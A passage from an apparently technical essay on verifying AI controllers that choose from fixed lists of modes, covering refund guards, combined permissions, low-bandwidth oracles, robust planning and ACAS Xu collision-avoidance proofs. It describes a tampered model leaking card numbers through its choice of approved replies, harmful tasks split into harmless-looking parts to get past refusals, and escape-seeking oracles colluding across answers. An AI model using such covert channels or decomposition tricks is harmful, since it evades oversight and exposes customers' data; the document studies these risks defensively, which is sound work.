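This is quick to do for the furniture shop's £500 limit on monthly refunds. Only the refund action changes the running total, so the other twenty-three modes preserve the limit. A guard between the language model and the payment system blocks any refund that would break it. The selector must not be able to change the total. If the language model kept the total in its own notes, a persuasive customer might get it to record the wrong figure, and the proof would no longer apply.

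The guard also has to check and update the refund total as one indivisible operation. Suppose an account has had £460 in refunds, and two conversations about it each trigger a request for another £40 at the same moment. If both checks read the old total before either refund updates it, both pass, and the account ends up with £540 in refunds. The condition also limits only the total for each account, so a customer with ten accounts can collect £5,000 without breaking it.

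Many desirable conditions are too weak to serve as invariants. "The drone is above the ground" is true of a drone one metre up and falling at ten metres per second, but will be false a moment later whatever the selector does. Engineers have to strengthen the condition to something like "the drone has enough height left to stop its descent", and allow a mode only if the stronger condition will still hold afterwards. Libraries of verified robot manoeuvres use a related condition, that each manoeuvre must end in a state from which the next is known to be safe.

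Some properties are also beyond what any guard can enforce. Franco and Gershenson cite a result by Schneider that a monitor watching a program run can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. The shop's guard can ensure that no account goes over £500, but no such monitor can ensure that every customer eventually gets an answer.

For policies trained by trial and error, proofs about whole runs are much rarer than proofs about single decisions. Only three of the methods that Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) compare in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* cover several steps. They note that a policy can resist small disturbances at every step and still become unsafe as errors accumulate. Developers sometimes train a second neural network to act as the Lyapunov function, which can work, but someone then has to verify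 that network too.

### Permissions that combine

Customer-service libraries tend to fail when one action makes another harmful, and rarely by amplifying errors as the drone did. Suppose the shop adds an action that changes the email address on an account. This reveals nothing by itself, and resending a receipt is harmless when it goes to the customer. But if the email address is changed to a stranger's, resending a receipt can give that stranger the customer's home address.

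Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, uses a minimal example to prove that two agents can each be safe alone but unsafe together. One agent has ability *u*, the other has ability *v*, and a forbidden ability *f* is available only when both are present. Abilities often combine in ordinary work. Among 900 recorded runs from public benchmarks in which AI systems used several tools, 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier results together. This figure measures how often abilities combine, not how often the result is harmful. Spera acknowledges that security engineers have studied the problem for decades. Franco and Gershenson cite an older proof by McCullough that connecting two secure systems can produce an insecure one.

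Language models that check each request separately have the same weakness. Franco and Gershenson summarise experiments by Kothamasu and colleagues in which models refused 88.3% to 96.4% of harmful tasks when they saw the whole task. When the researchers split the tasks into harmless-looking parts and sent each part to a separate session, the refusal rate fell to between 5.5% and 16.6%.

If the rules for combining abilities are known, however, checking every order is easy. Spera's method starts with the abilities that the library provides, adds whatever the rules produce from them, and repeats until nothing new appears. No rule leads out of the final set, so the set is an invariant, and if it contains nothing forbidden, no sequence of modes can reach anything forbidden. The time needed to compute the set is proportional to the size of the rule list. Writing the list is harder, because somebody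 has to realise that a changed email address and a resent receipt together expose a home address, and the method can't find a combination that nobody wrote down.

### Choosing as a way of communicating

Even replies that do nothing when combined can carry a message, because the choice between them conveys information. A choice between two equally likely replies carries one bit, and a choice among twenty carries up to log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. A hundred turns with the shop's assistant can therefore carry up to 432 bits, enough for about 90 letters of text.

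Suppose the language model has access to a customer's payment details, and an attacker has tampered with it so that it uses the twenty approved replies as a code for the numbers 0 to 19. Thirteen replies are then enough to transmit a sixteen-digit card number. Someone reading the conversation would see only an unhelpful assistant, and a check on the wording of the replies cannot detect the leak, because the staff approved every reply.

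These figures are upper limits. A selector that has to give sensible replies has less freedom, and one that picks its reply by a fixed public rule has none. The shop can also limit the number of replies in a conversation. Ten replies carry at most 43 bits, too few to specify a full card number, but the attacker could start another conversation. The shop would protect card numbers better by never giving them to the selector.

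### Oracles that answer from a list

The same count of bits underlies a proposal for controlling AI systems far more capable than people. An *oracle* is an AI system that can only answer questions, but its answers might still persuade or trick people into giving it more power. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and has at least one possible output that would get it released. Their *low-bandwidth oracle* can answer only from a list *L* from which people have removed every answer that might lead to its release. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no".

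One proposal for open-ended questions is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. Nobody knows how to make that estimate for a system much cleverer than its users, so a cautious designer would have to set a very low limit.

The oracle must also maximise only the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are each safe but dangerous together. Using several oracles creates the same risk. Suppose people trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If nobody can judge the first half until the second arrives, the oracles can each supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain when it works. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose breaking the question into parts that people can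 verify independently, then checking and rewarding each part before asking for the next. This excludes questions whose parts make sense only together.

Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers doesn't stop its answer from changing what it predicts. If it names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy that share and make the prediction true. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a fictional company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without a prediction, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If the company would have made 6 without a prediction and the oracle publishes a prediction of 6, the profit is 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would be accurate, because publishing it would produce a profit of 10.5. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it.

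*Contest*, a post offering a prize for good questions to put to oracles, argues that giving such an oracle only a few possible answers limits its scope for manipulation. This is persuasive when every answer has minor consequences, but less so if people ask which of ten national policies to adopt and then follow the advice. The answer carries only 3.3 bits, which limits how detailed it can be, but it still determines what a government does, and the oracle might prefer the policy that leaves it with the most influence.

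The requirement that the oracle care only about its current answer may be the hardest to meet. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* builds this into its mathematical model, but a trained system might not match the model, and people can't tell what the system is trying to achieve by inspecting the list of answers it chooses from. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that such short-sightedness is probably necessary for safety. It also argues that an oracle indifferent to the effects of its predictions is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody currently knows how to train one reliably.

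## Proofs about the capability lost to a fixed list

A drone with four verified modes will sometimes need to do something that none of them does. How much capability it loses depends on the task as well as the length of the list. The simplest calculation is how many modes a list needs to always include one close to the ideal action.

### Covering every situation

Suppose *d* numbers describe an action, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The ideal action could be any point in this *d*-dimensional cube, and the system may miss it by at most 0.05 in each number. Each mode is then close enough to any ideal action within a range 0.1 wide in each number, so ten modes cover one dimension and 10^*d* cover the cube. Fewer modes cannot cover the cube, because each covers at most one part in 10^*d* of its volume.

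A drone that sets only its speed and heading therefore needs 100 modes, and a robot arm with six joints needs a million. Checking the arm's modes at one per second would take about twelve days, which is feasible. But the dwell-time test for whole runs has an inequality for every ordered pair of modes. The arm has about a trillion such pairs, and checking them at the same rate would take about 32,000 years. Halving the permitted error would also multiply the number of modes the arm needs by 64.

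Real tasks rarely need the whole cube. An arm that moves cups from a shelf to a table has six joints, but its useful positions may all lie near a surface that two numbers can describe, so about 100 modes may be enough. Driving planners that choose among stored trajectories rely on the same fact, since a car can follow very few of the paths one could draw. Such a library is as easy to check as any other list of 100. However, the assumption that the useful actions stay near the surface remains unproved. If they don't, the arm will lack an action it needs, which is a safety problem if that action would have avoided a collision.

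Symmetry also shortens the list. "Turn left by 30 degrees" is the same manoeuvre wherever the drone is, so the list needs one mode for it rather than one for each position. One proof then covers every position, but only for properties that share the symmetry. A proof that the turn takes the drone at most three metres sideways holds everywhere, but a proof that the drone stays inside the garden doesn't, because that depends on where the drone starts.

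The remaining way around the limits of a fixed list is to leave a blank in an item, as in "climb to ___ metres". One item then covers thousands of behaviours, but the checker needs a single safety argument that holds for every value. This is often possible for a number with a regular effect, but hopeless for free text.

### Committing to a few plans in advance

The coverage count includes every miss of more than 0.05 as a failure, even if it barely affects the result. Researchers in operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, instead compare the cost of the best plan on a list with the cost of the best possible plan. Bertsimas and Caramanis introduced this problem in 2010 as *finite adaptability*. *K-Adaptability in Two-Stage Robust Binary Programming* (Hanasusanto, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2014) studies it for plans made of yes-or-no choices, such as which factory serves which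 customer.

The planner first makes a decision *x* that cannot wait, such as where to build, and writes *K* plans *y*₁, …, *y*_K. The planner then learns the value of ξ, which stands for everything unknown until that point, such as the day's demand, and uses whichever plan is cheapest. If *f* is the total cost, the planner wants to achieve

min over *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*_K of [ max over ξ of ( min over *k* of *f*(*x*, *y*_k, ξ) ) ].

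The planner chooses the list with the best worst-case result. A fully flexible planner could pick any plan after learning ξ, and the difference between the two planners' results is the capability lost by using the list. Kurtz (2024), in *Bounding the Optimal Number of Policies for Robust K-Adaptability*, points out that short lists are useful in radiotherapy and disaster management, where a doctor or planner has to approve each plan.

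A few plans are enough if the unknowns affect only costs and not which plans are possible. Hanasusanto and colleagues prove that when the costs are linear in *n* unknowns, *n* + 1 plans achieve the same worst-case cost as full flexibility, however many plans exist. Kurtz extends this to many non-linear costs.

To see why, suppose the furniture shop has three delivery plans whose costs depend on one unknown, the share of the day's orders that come from the north of the city.

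| Share of orders from the north | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £200 | £800 | £1,100 |
| 0.5 | £500 | £500 | £600 |
| 1 | £800 | £200 | £100 |

If the costs change steadily between these points, the worst case is an even split, where the cheapest plan costs £500. Plans A and B achieve this by themselves, so the shop can drop plan C without making the worst case worse. With one unknown, each plan's cost is a straight line, and the worst case lies where two lines cross. With two unknowns, each cost is a plane, and the worst case lies where three planes meet. With *n* unknowns, it lies where the costs of *n* + 1 plans meet.

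The guarantee covers only the worst case. Without plan C, the shop pays £200 instead of £100 on days when every order comes from the north. Hanasusanto and colleagues give an example in which losses of this kind are large. In a version of it with money, a company has twenty switches, each equally likely to gain or lose it £1 if switched on. In the worst case all twenty would lose money, and the best choice is to leave them all off, so a list with that single plan is as good as full flexibility. But a company that can set each switch after seeing which ones pay will gain £10 on average, and a list has to contain all 2^20 plans (about a million) to match that. The best pair of plans gains only about £1.76 on average.

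A short list can also fail in the worst case if the unknowns determine which plans are possible. Hanasusanto and colleagues prove that the list may then have to include every feasible plan. For example, if a drone must land on one of 1,000 rooftops and any one might turn out to be the only clear one, a list of 999 landing plans could leave it with nowhere to land. Kurtz finds smaller bounds on the list's length for some problems by dividing the possible situations into regions where the same plans stay possible, and allowing *n* + 1 plans for each region. But the number of plans can still grow exponentially with the number of unknowns.

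Lengthening the list does not always help either. Bertsimas and Caramanis gave a condition under which the loss should vanish as the list grows, but Kedad-Sidhoum, Medvedev and Meunier (2023) found counterexamples in *Finite adaptability in two-stage robust optimization*. In one, the minimum objective value is 0 with full flexibility but at least 2 with any finite list, however long, because an equation must hold exactly for every value of a continuous unknown. A slot could satisfy the equation at a low objective value, but a list of fixed values can't. In the other counterexample, no finite list works at all. Their corrected condition is that the early decision *x* must leave a nearly optimal plan available in every situation, and that this plan must still work if the situation changes slightly. Each plan then covers a small neighbourhood of situations, and finitely many neighbourhoods cover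 them all.

Finding the best list can be difficult even when a good one exists. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) reports that the problem is NP-hard even with only two plans, so no known method is fast in every case, but that it is manageable with few unknowns, few decisions or few uncertain constraints. Hanasusanto and colleagues tried to choose factory sites together with plans for serving customers. With ten candidate sites, their solver found the best pair of plans in about a second. With forty, it never finished within two hours, but the cost of its best answers by then was within about 9% of a lower bound.

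Finding the worst case of an existing list is easier. It provably takes only polynomial time if the unknowns affect only costs, or if the number of plans is fixed. The problem becomes NP-hard when the list can grow and the unknowns also affect which plans are possible, which is another reason to keep the list short.

All these results assume a selector that learns the unknowns exactly and always picks the cheapest plan. Selection errors add to the loss.

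### Stored behaviours in sequence

A robot makes thousands of decisions in a row, so its library has to be judged by the sequences it allows. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, an *option* is a stored policy with a set of states where it can start and a rule for when it stops. For example, "walk to the door" is an option that may take many steps.

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) showed that planning with a fixed set of options is optimal only relative to those options. Let *V*\*(*s*) be the highest expected reward from state *s* when the system can choose any action, and *V*\*_O(*s*) the highest when it can choose only from the set of options *O*. Planning finds the policy that achieves *V*\*_O(*s*), which may be lower than *V*\*(*s*). If the planner's model of each option is accurate, the system is guaranteed to achieve the value it planned for.

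Sutton and colleagues use the example of a grid of four connected rooms. The robot has eight options, two per room, and each takes it to one of the room's two hallways. When the goal is in a hallway, the planner finds a complete and optimal policy after two rounds of calculation. When the goal is in the middle of a room, the robot can never reach it, because every option ends in a hallway. When they add the four single-step moves (up, down, left and right), the planner finds close to the correct values everywhere by the fourth round.

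The single steps restore the lost capability because they make every route possible, including routes that engineers wanted to exclude. Suppose one room contained a staircase and all eight hallway options kept well away from it. An engineer could verify this by checking the eight options, but that check would not cover a selector that can also take single steps in any direction.

An agent limited to certain sets of options loses only a little capability. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies four classes of options for which the loss has a proven upper limit. The limit extends to libraries with several levels, where options call other options, if values change smoothly between levels and each level offers a rich enough choice of policies. Anyone relying on this extension has to show that both assumptions hold for their task.

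A library can also reduce capability because the system has to finish each behaviour it starts. In *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) separate the loss while the system is running from the loss in what it learns. They find that changing how the system executes its subtasks and changing what it learns from bring complementary gains. The dwell time that stabilised the drone is a deliberate commitment of this kind, so some of the drone's safety comes with a loss of capability.

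Modules developed separately may waste effort even when each does its own job perfectly. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* distinguishes policies in which each subtask is optimal by itself from policies that are the best the whole hierarchy allows. For example, a module that always uses the nearest door leaves the room as quickly as possible, but it lengthens the journey if the goal is beyond the other door.

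### Answering at once

A language model can lose capability even when the right answer is on its list, because it may not be allowed to write out the steps it needs to reach that answer. Tam and colleagues found in 2024 that restricting a model's output format can make its answers less accurate. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues then looked for a mathematical explanation of this effect in *CRANE* (2025).

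Most language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. *TC0* is the class of problems that this kind of wide, shallow computation can solve. More exactly, it contains the problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows and whose size grows only polynomially. The circuits use threshold gates, which output 1 if at least (or at most) a set number of their inputs are 1. For example, deciding which of two candidates got more votes is in TC0, because it only requires counting.

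The proof uses Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem that a circuit of constant depth *C* can reproduce a transformer's calculation of one token, provided the precision of the model's arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the list of permitted answers is finite, the longest answer has a fixed number of tokens, *N*. Stacking *N* of the circuits gives a depth of about *N* × *C*, which is still constant. So the model can solve only problems in TC0, however well it is trained.

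Deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links is probably a problem outside TC0. The shop would face this problem if it asked whether changing an email address could lead, through any chain of single steps, to someone seeing a home address. The problem is as hard as any in *NL*, the class of problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess. Nobody has proved that NL contains problems outside TC0, but most theorists believe it does. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can be correct for every network when it must answer "yes" or "no" immediately.

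The limit no longer applies if the model can write out its reasoning first. For any computation that takes a polynomial number of steps, some fixed-depth transformer can carry it out by writing one token per step. Banerjee and colleagues prove that this still holds when the output must be reasoning followed by an answer from the permitted set.

Their method, also called CRANE, lets the model write freely until it produces a marker that opens the answer. The software then blocks every token that the output rules forbid, until the model produces a closing marker. They tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with variables in place of numbers and formulas as answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

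| Model | No rules, no reasoning | Rules, no reasoning | No rules, reasoning | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21 | 22 | 26 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 36 | 35 | 37 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 26 | 30 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 18 | 20 | 24 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 42 | 42 | 42 | 45 |
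| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 29 | 30 | 32 | 38 |
| QwQ-32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

CRANE beat the best alternative by 2 to 10 points. The first two columns are almost the same for most models, which suggests that most of the harm came from the missing reasoning rather than from the output rules themselves.

The results were different on FOLIO, a set of 203 logic problems that the models had to translate into formal notation. The rules for this task allowed reasoning inside comments, and all three models did better with the rules than with free reasoning and no rules. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, had an accuracy of 39% with the rules, 32% without them and 46% with CRANE. The rules probably helped because far more of the translations were in valid notation.

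These experiments do not test the theorem directly, because it covers only finite sets of answers and the rules for GSM-Symbolic allow infinitely many formulas. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to infinite sets. All nine models were also small and far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

The theorem is about inputs that grow without limit, so it does not give the size of network at which a particular model will fail. A circuit can find paths by combining single links into two-step connections, then those into four-step ones, doubling the length each round. Ten rounds are enough for 1,000 points and twenty for a million. A model with dozens of layers might therefore have enough depth for any network it is likely to be given, though it could still fail on small ones for other reasons. Similarly, the result about reasoning shows that a suitable transformer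 exists, but not that training will produce it.

The theorem depends on whether the space for working can grow with the problem, not on how long the list is. It therefore applies to a model that may write any reply of up to 100 tokens, just as it does to one that may write only "yes" or "no". A system that acts many times can gain this space if some of its modes write notes that the selector can read later. Similarly, a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has only a short list of moves but can carry out any computation by repeating them.

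Blocking tokens one at a time can also distort the model's choice between permitted answers. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, give an example with two permitted answers, which could be the shop's replies "Thanks" and "Your order is cancelled". Suppose the model starts with "Your" 40% of the time, but nearly always continues with something that is not on the list, such as "Your chair may be unsafe". The software blocks those continuations, so the restricted model sends the cancellation 40% of the time. In their example, the corresponding answer would make up only about 6% of the permitted answers written by an unrestricted model. With twenty replies, the shop can avoid the problem by comparing the model's probabilities for whole replies.

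### Moving the work into the selector

On GSM-Symbolic, the models wrote an average of 17 to 36 tokens per problem when they had to answer immediately under the rules, and 131 to 269 with CRANE. The models regain capability because the selector does a long computation that nobody has verified. The shop's 144 checks still hold as long as none of the model's reasoning reaches the customer or fills a slot, but whether the model picks the right mode now depends on a long piece of free text. A model that can work out a better answer may also be better at finding ways to combine harmless modes into a harmful sequence, which makes invariants for whole runs more important.

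In the proof, the model's reasoning would be easy to check. Each token comes from a finite set and records one step of a Turing machine, so a simple program could confirm that every step follows from the ones before. Real models reason in ordinary language, where no such rule connects one sentence to the next.

Designers can sometimes move the work into the library instead. For example, engineers can prove that an ordinary search program finds paths correctly in networks of every size. If the library includes this program as a mode, the selector only has to recognise that the question is about a path. This is possible only for jobs that somebody can specify precisely, so it doesn't work for deciding whether a customer's message describes an injury.

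For some questions, designers can check the evidence for the model's answer instead of verifying its reasoning. If the model answers that a path exists from one point to another in a network, it can list the links, and a short program can confirm that each one is real and leads to the next. If it answers that there is no path, it can give a set of points that includes the start, excludes the destination and has no link leading out of it. That set is an invariant, like the closed set of abilities in Spera's method. The evidence needs a slot that grows with the network, but one simple rule can check whatever the model puts there. A faulty or hostile selector could still fail to answer, but the check would reject any false answer it gave.

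## Formal verification of aircraft collision-avoidance advisories

The proofs so far concern idealised systems. One of the most studied real controllers is ACAS Xu, the version of Airborne Collision Avoidance System X that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. An early prototype has a library of five behaviour modes and a selector made of small neural networks. Since 2017, researchers have used this prototype as a standard benchmark for proofs about such selectors.

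The system is a last resort for the final minute or so before a possible collision, when flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep two aircraft apart. Once a second, the prototype issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no alert. The other four tell the aircraft to turn left or right, either weakly (1.5 degrees per second) or strongly (3 degrees per second). Reading this list reveals little about safety, which depends almost entirely on how the prototype chooses among the advisories, because a left turn that prevents one collision could cause another.

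### From a table to 45 networks

TCAS, the older system on airliners, selects its advisories with if-then rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that changing any rule can affect the collision risk and the number of false alarms in ways that are hard to predict, so even small changes need extensive analysis. For ACAS X, engineers had a computer work out the best advisory for each situation and stored the results in a table.

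The ACAS Xu prototype describes a situation with seven numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the *intruder*), its direction, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are at about the same height, and the previous advisory. Engineers divide the possible situations into a grid. They assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an alert. They also estimate how likely each next situation is after each advisory, allowing for slow responses and unpredictable intruders. A program then works backwards from the moment of closest approach, calculating the expected penalty of each advisory at every grid point. In flight, the system interpolates between the grid points nearest the current situation and issues the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

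The prototype's table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which worried engineers because certified aircraft computers have little memory. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a replacement that needs less than 3 megabytes and consists of 45 neural networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine time bands. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units and scores each of the five advisories. According to *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), networks of this kind performed about as well as the table in simulation.

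The selector therefore works in two stages. First, a simple rule uses the previous advisory and the time band to choose a network, and anyone can check this rule by reading it. The chosen network then picks the advisory. Nobody can tell what the network will do by reading its roughly 13,300 learned numbers, but it has only five possible outputs, so engineers can write precise claims about when each should appear and use a program to try to prove them.

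### Proofs about single decisions

Reluplex is a program that takes a network and a property, such as never advising "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead, and searches for an input that breaks the property. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the stated range, including those between the grid points of the original table.

Each of a network's 300 hidden units computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and outputs the sum; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear formula, and a standard method called simplex can quickly find an input that breaks the property, if one exists. But 300 units have 2^300 possible patterns, far too many to check one by one.

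Reluplex avoids trying most of these patterns. It treats each unit's sum and output as separate variables and at first lets the output differ from what the sum implies. It finds values that satisfy all the linear equations, then corrects the mismatches one at a time. If it has to correct the same unit five times, it splits the problem into two cases, with that unit on in one and off in the other. It also tracks the highest and lowest values that each variable can take. For example, if a unit computes −*x* and *x* must lie between 0 and 1, the unit is always off and needs no split. After the program split on about 10% of the units, these limits often determined whether each remaining unit was on or off.

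Guy Katz and colleagues tried to prove ten properties, some of them for many networks. The table gives the number of networks with each result and the computing time for the checks that finished.

| Property | Proved | Broken | Unfinished | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: for a distant, much slower intruder, "clear of conflict" scores well | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2: in similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
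| 3 and 4: with an intruder directly ahead, never "clear of conflict" | 84 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10: consistent advice in a particular region | 4 | 0 | 0 | 89 |
| 7: with a large vertical separation, never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8: with a large vertical separation after "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |

Property 2 failed because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so after advising a turn, they may advise another even when the intruder is far away. The researchers judged this acceptable, which means the property was wrong rather than the networks. Checking property 8 revealed a real discrepancy between a network and the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

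Newer tools are much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, gave thirteen tools 186 claims based on the same ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Three tools settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. They therefore also settled the five cases that Reluplex had left unfinished. The time limits allow at most six hours for the whole set, whereas the finished checks in 2017 took about ten days. (The three tools also used graphics processors.)

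Verification tools can be wrong. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed, so its proofs are not completely certain. In the 2026 competition, three other tools gave 50 wrong or unsupported answers on the ACAS Xu claims, 46 of them from an early version of a new tool. A counterexample is easy to confirm by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check. In the long term, the organisers aim to require a proof that can be checked separately.

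Proofs about single decisions are also possible for much larger networks. The competition's best tool proved all 18 claims about an image-recognition network with 138 million parameters. However, each claim concerned limited changes to one picture, while the ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of distance, angle and speed. The best tool settled only 38 of another 60 claims, which were about other image networks and were chosen to include hard cases.

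### Working backwards from a collision

None of the ten properties guarantees that the aircraft will not collide. Even if a network always advises a turn when an intruder is straight ahead, the turn could come too late or a later advisory could undo it. Every advisory affects both the situation and which network is used in the next second, so decisions that are reasonable individually can be unsafe in combination, much as the drone's two stable modes were.

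Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the prototype never allows a collision. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys each advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. A real system would face much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these. They counted a collision whenever the aircraft were at the same height and less than 500 feet apart horizontally, the usual definition of a near mid-air collision.

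Their method rounds each situation to a grid before giving it to the network, and works backwards:

1. Divide all the possible collisions into boxes. The first attempt used 1,267,200 boxes, with steps of 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading.
2. For each box, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. This is possible because the last advisory fixes the rate of turn.
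3. Run the network on every grid point in that earlier region, and keep only the points where it gives the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat from the remaining points. If none remain, no encounter can end in that box. If the trail leads back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, outside the system's range, then an encounter that starts safely can end in a collision.

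The method only requires running the networks, so their size and internal structure matter little. But the situation must be described by only a few numbers, or the grid would have too many points, so the method would not work for a controller that steers from camera images.

A collision found this way might be caused by the rounding, so Bak and Tran replay it on the original system. If the original avoids the collision, they make the grid finer and search again. They prove that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original. However, the original could still be unsafe when the rounded system is safe.

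The search found real collisions in the original system, usually in less than a minute. In one, a fast intruder comes into range of a slow aircraft, and they collide even though the system immediately advises a turn. Bak and Tran suggest that the system might need a longer range so that it can turn earlier. But even at the lowest permitted speed of 100 feet per second, the aircraft has about 46 seconds to get 500 feet away from the intruder, enough time to fly 4,600 feet. Some sequence of the same five advisories would have prevented the collision, so the fault was in how the system chose among its advisories, not in which ones it had.

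Another collision is more worrying because it would not have happened without the system. The intruder approaches from behind, and the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path. The system then issues an advisory to turn, and the turn takes the aircraft back into that path.

A third encounter lasts 159 seconds and involves an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right, just as the intruder's direction passes the point where its angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The intruder has hardly moved, but one of the network's inputs has changed by its full range. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

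Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so the researchers tried the proof again for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. This time it succeeded, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes, though it covers only the rounded system. When they tried 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found another real collision, at 964 feet per second.

The range of speeds that Bak and Tran proved safe is of little practical use, because almost all of it is faster than the published standard for ACAS Xu covers. The standard covers speeds up to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). Bak and Tran also proved the rounded system safe at one pair of lower speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder, in about a minute, but a real aircraft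 will meet intruders at many other speeds.

These results apply to an early prototype, not to the published standard's system, which also issues climb and descent advisories. Bak and Tran tested the networks but not the table that the networks imitate, so their work does not show whether the compression caused the collisions or the table would have allowed them too.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) presents a different way to verify safety throughout an encounter, for networks that advise climbing or descending. Earlier research had identified a set of advisories for each situation and proved that an aircraft following them stays safe for an unlimited time. Because this set serves as an invariant, a checker only has to show that each decision the network makes falls within it. This check, too, found unsafe advisories. In one case, the network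 told the aircraft to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and then to descend at least as fast.

### What simulation finds

Engineers had already tested the prototype in 1.5 million simulated encounters. To see how well simulation finds the collisions, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters under their own ideal assumptions, then another 100 with the aircraft starting at different heights.

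| | Aircraft at the same height | Aircraft approaching the same height |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest speed of own aircraft in a simulated collision (feet per second) | 452 | 343 |
| Highest speed reported from working backwards (feet per second) | 882 | 964 |

In the second setting, 150 million simulations produced only about seven collisions, and a single batch would have had about a 93% chance of containing none. The simulated collisions were also misleading because they involved only slow aircraft, while working backwards found collisions at more than twice the speed.

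Bak and Tran sampled evenly from all permitted speeds and angles, so these figures are not collision rates for real flights. Engineers who want realistic rates draw encounters from statistical models of air traffic. Sydney Katz and colleagues describe models based on nine months of radar data from most of the continental United States. Engineers can use these models to estimate how many collisions a system prevents, even when sensors are noisy and pilots respond slowly. Bak and Tran's search cannot provide that estimate because it does not distinguish a collision that might happen once in a billion flights from one that might happen every day.

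Simulation studies usually compare the number of collisions with and without the system. A system can do very well on this measure and still cause a few collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as in the encounter with the intruder approaching from behind. Regulators have to decide whether that is acceptable, but they can only do so if they know such cases exist, and searching through all encounters is much better than sampling at finding them.

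### Storing the network's mistakes

Christensen and colleagues, most of whom work at the German Aerospace Center, study a way to remove the errors that compression introduces. In their *Safety Net*, developers train a network to imitate the original table, run it at every grid point and store the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system rounds the situation to the nearest grid point. It uses the stored advisory if there is one for that point, and the network's answer otherwise.

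The combined system therefore agrees with the original table at every grid point, however inaccurate the network is, although a worse network leaves more mistakes to store. The researchers compared networks of many sizes and found that three to five hidden layers with about 50 to 100 units each worked best. They built the final versions for two simplified open-source systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents.

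| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Mistakes stored (approximate) | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the table of mistakes | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A version of ACAS X that uses only tables needs at least 4 GiB of memory, about 860 times as much as the first system and 18 times as much as the second. The first and second systems would both fit on a current flight computer with 512 MB.

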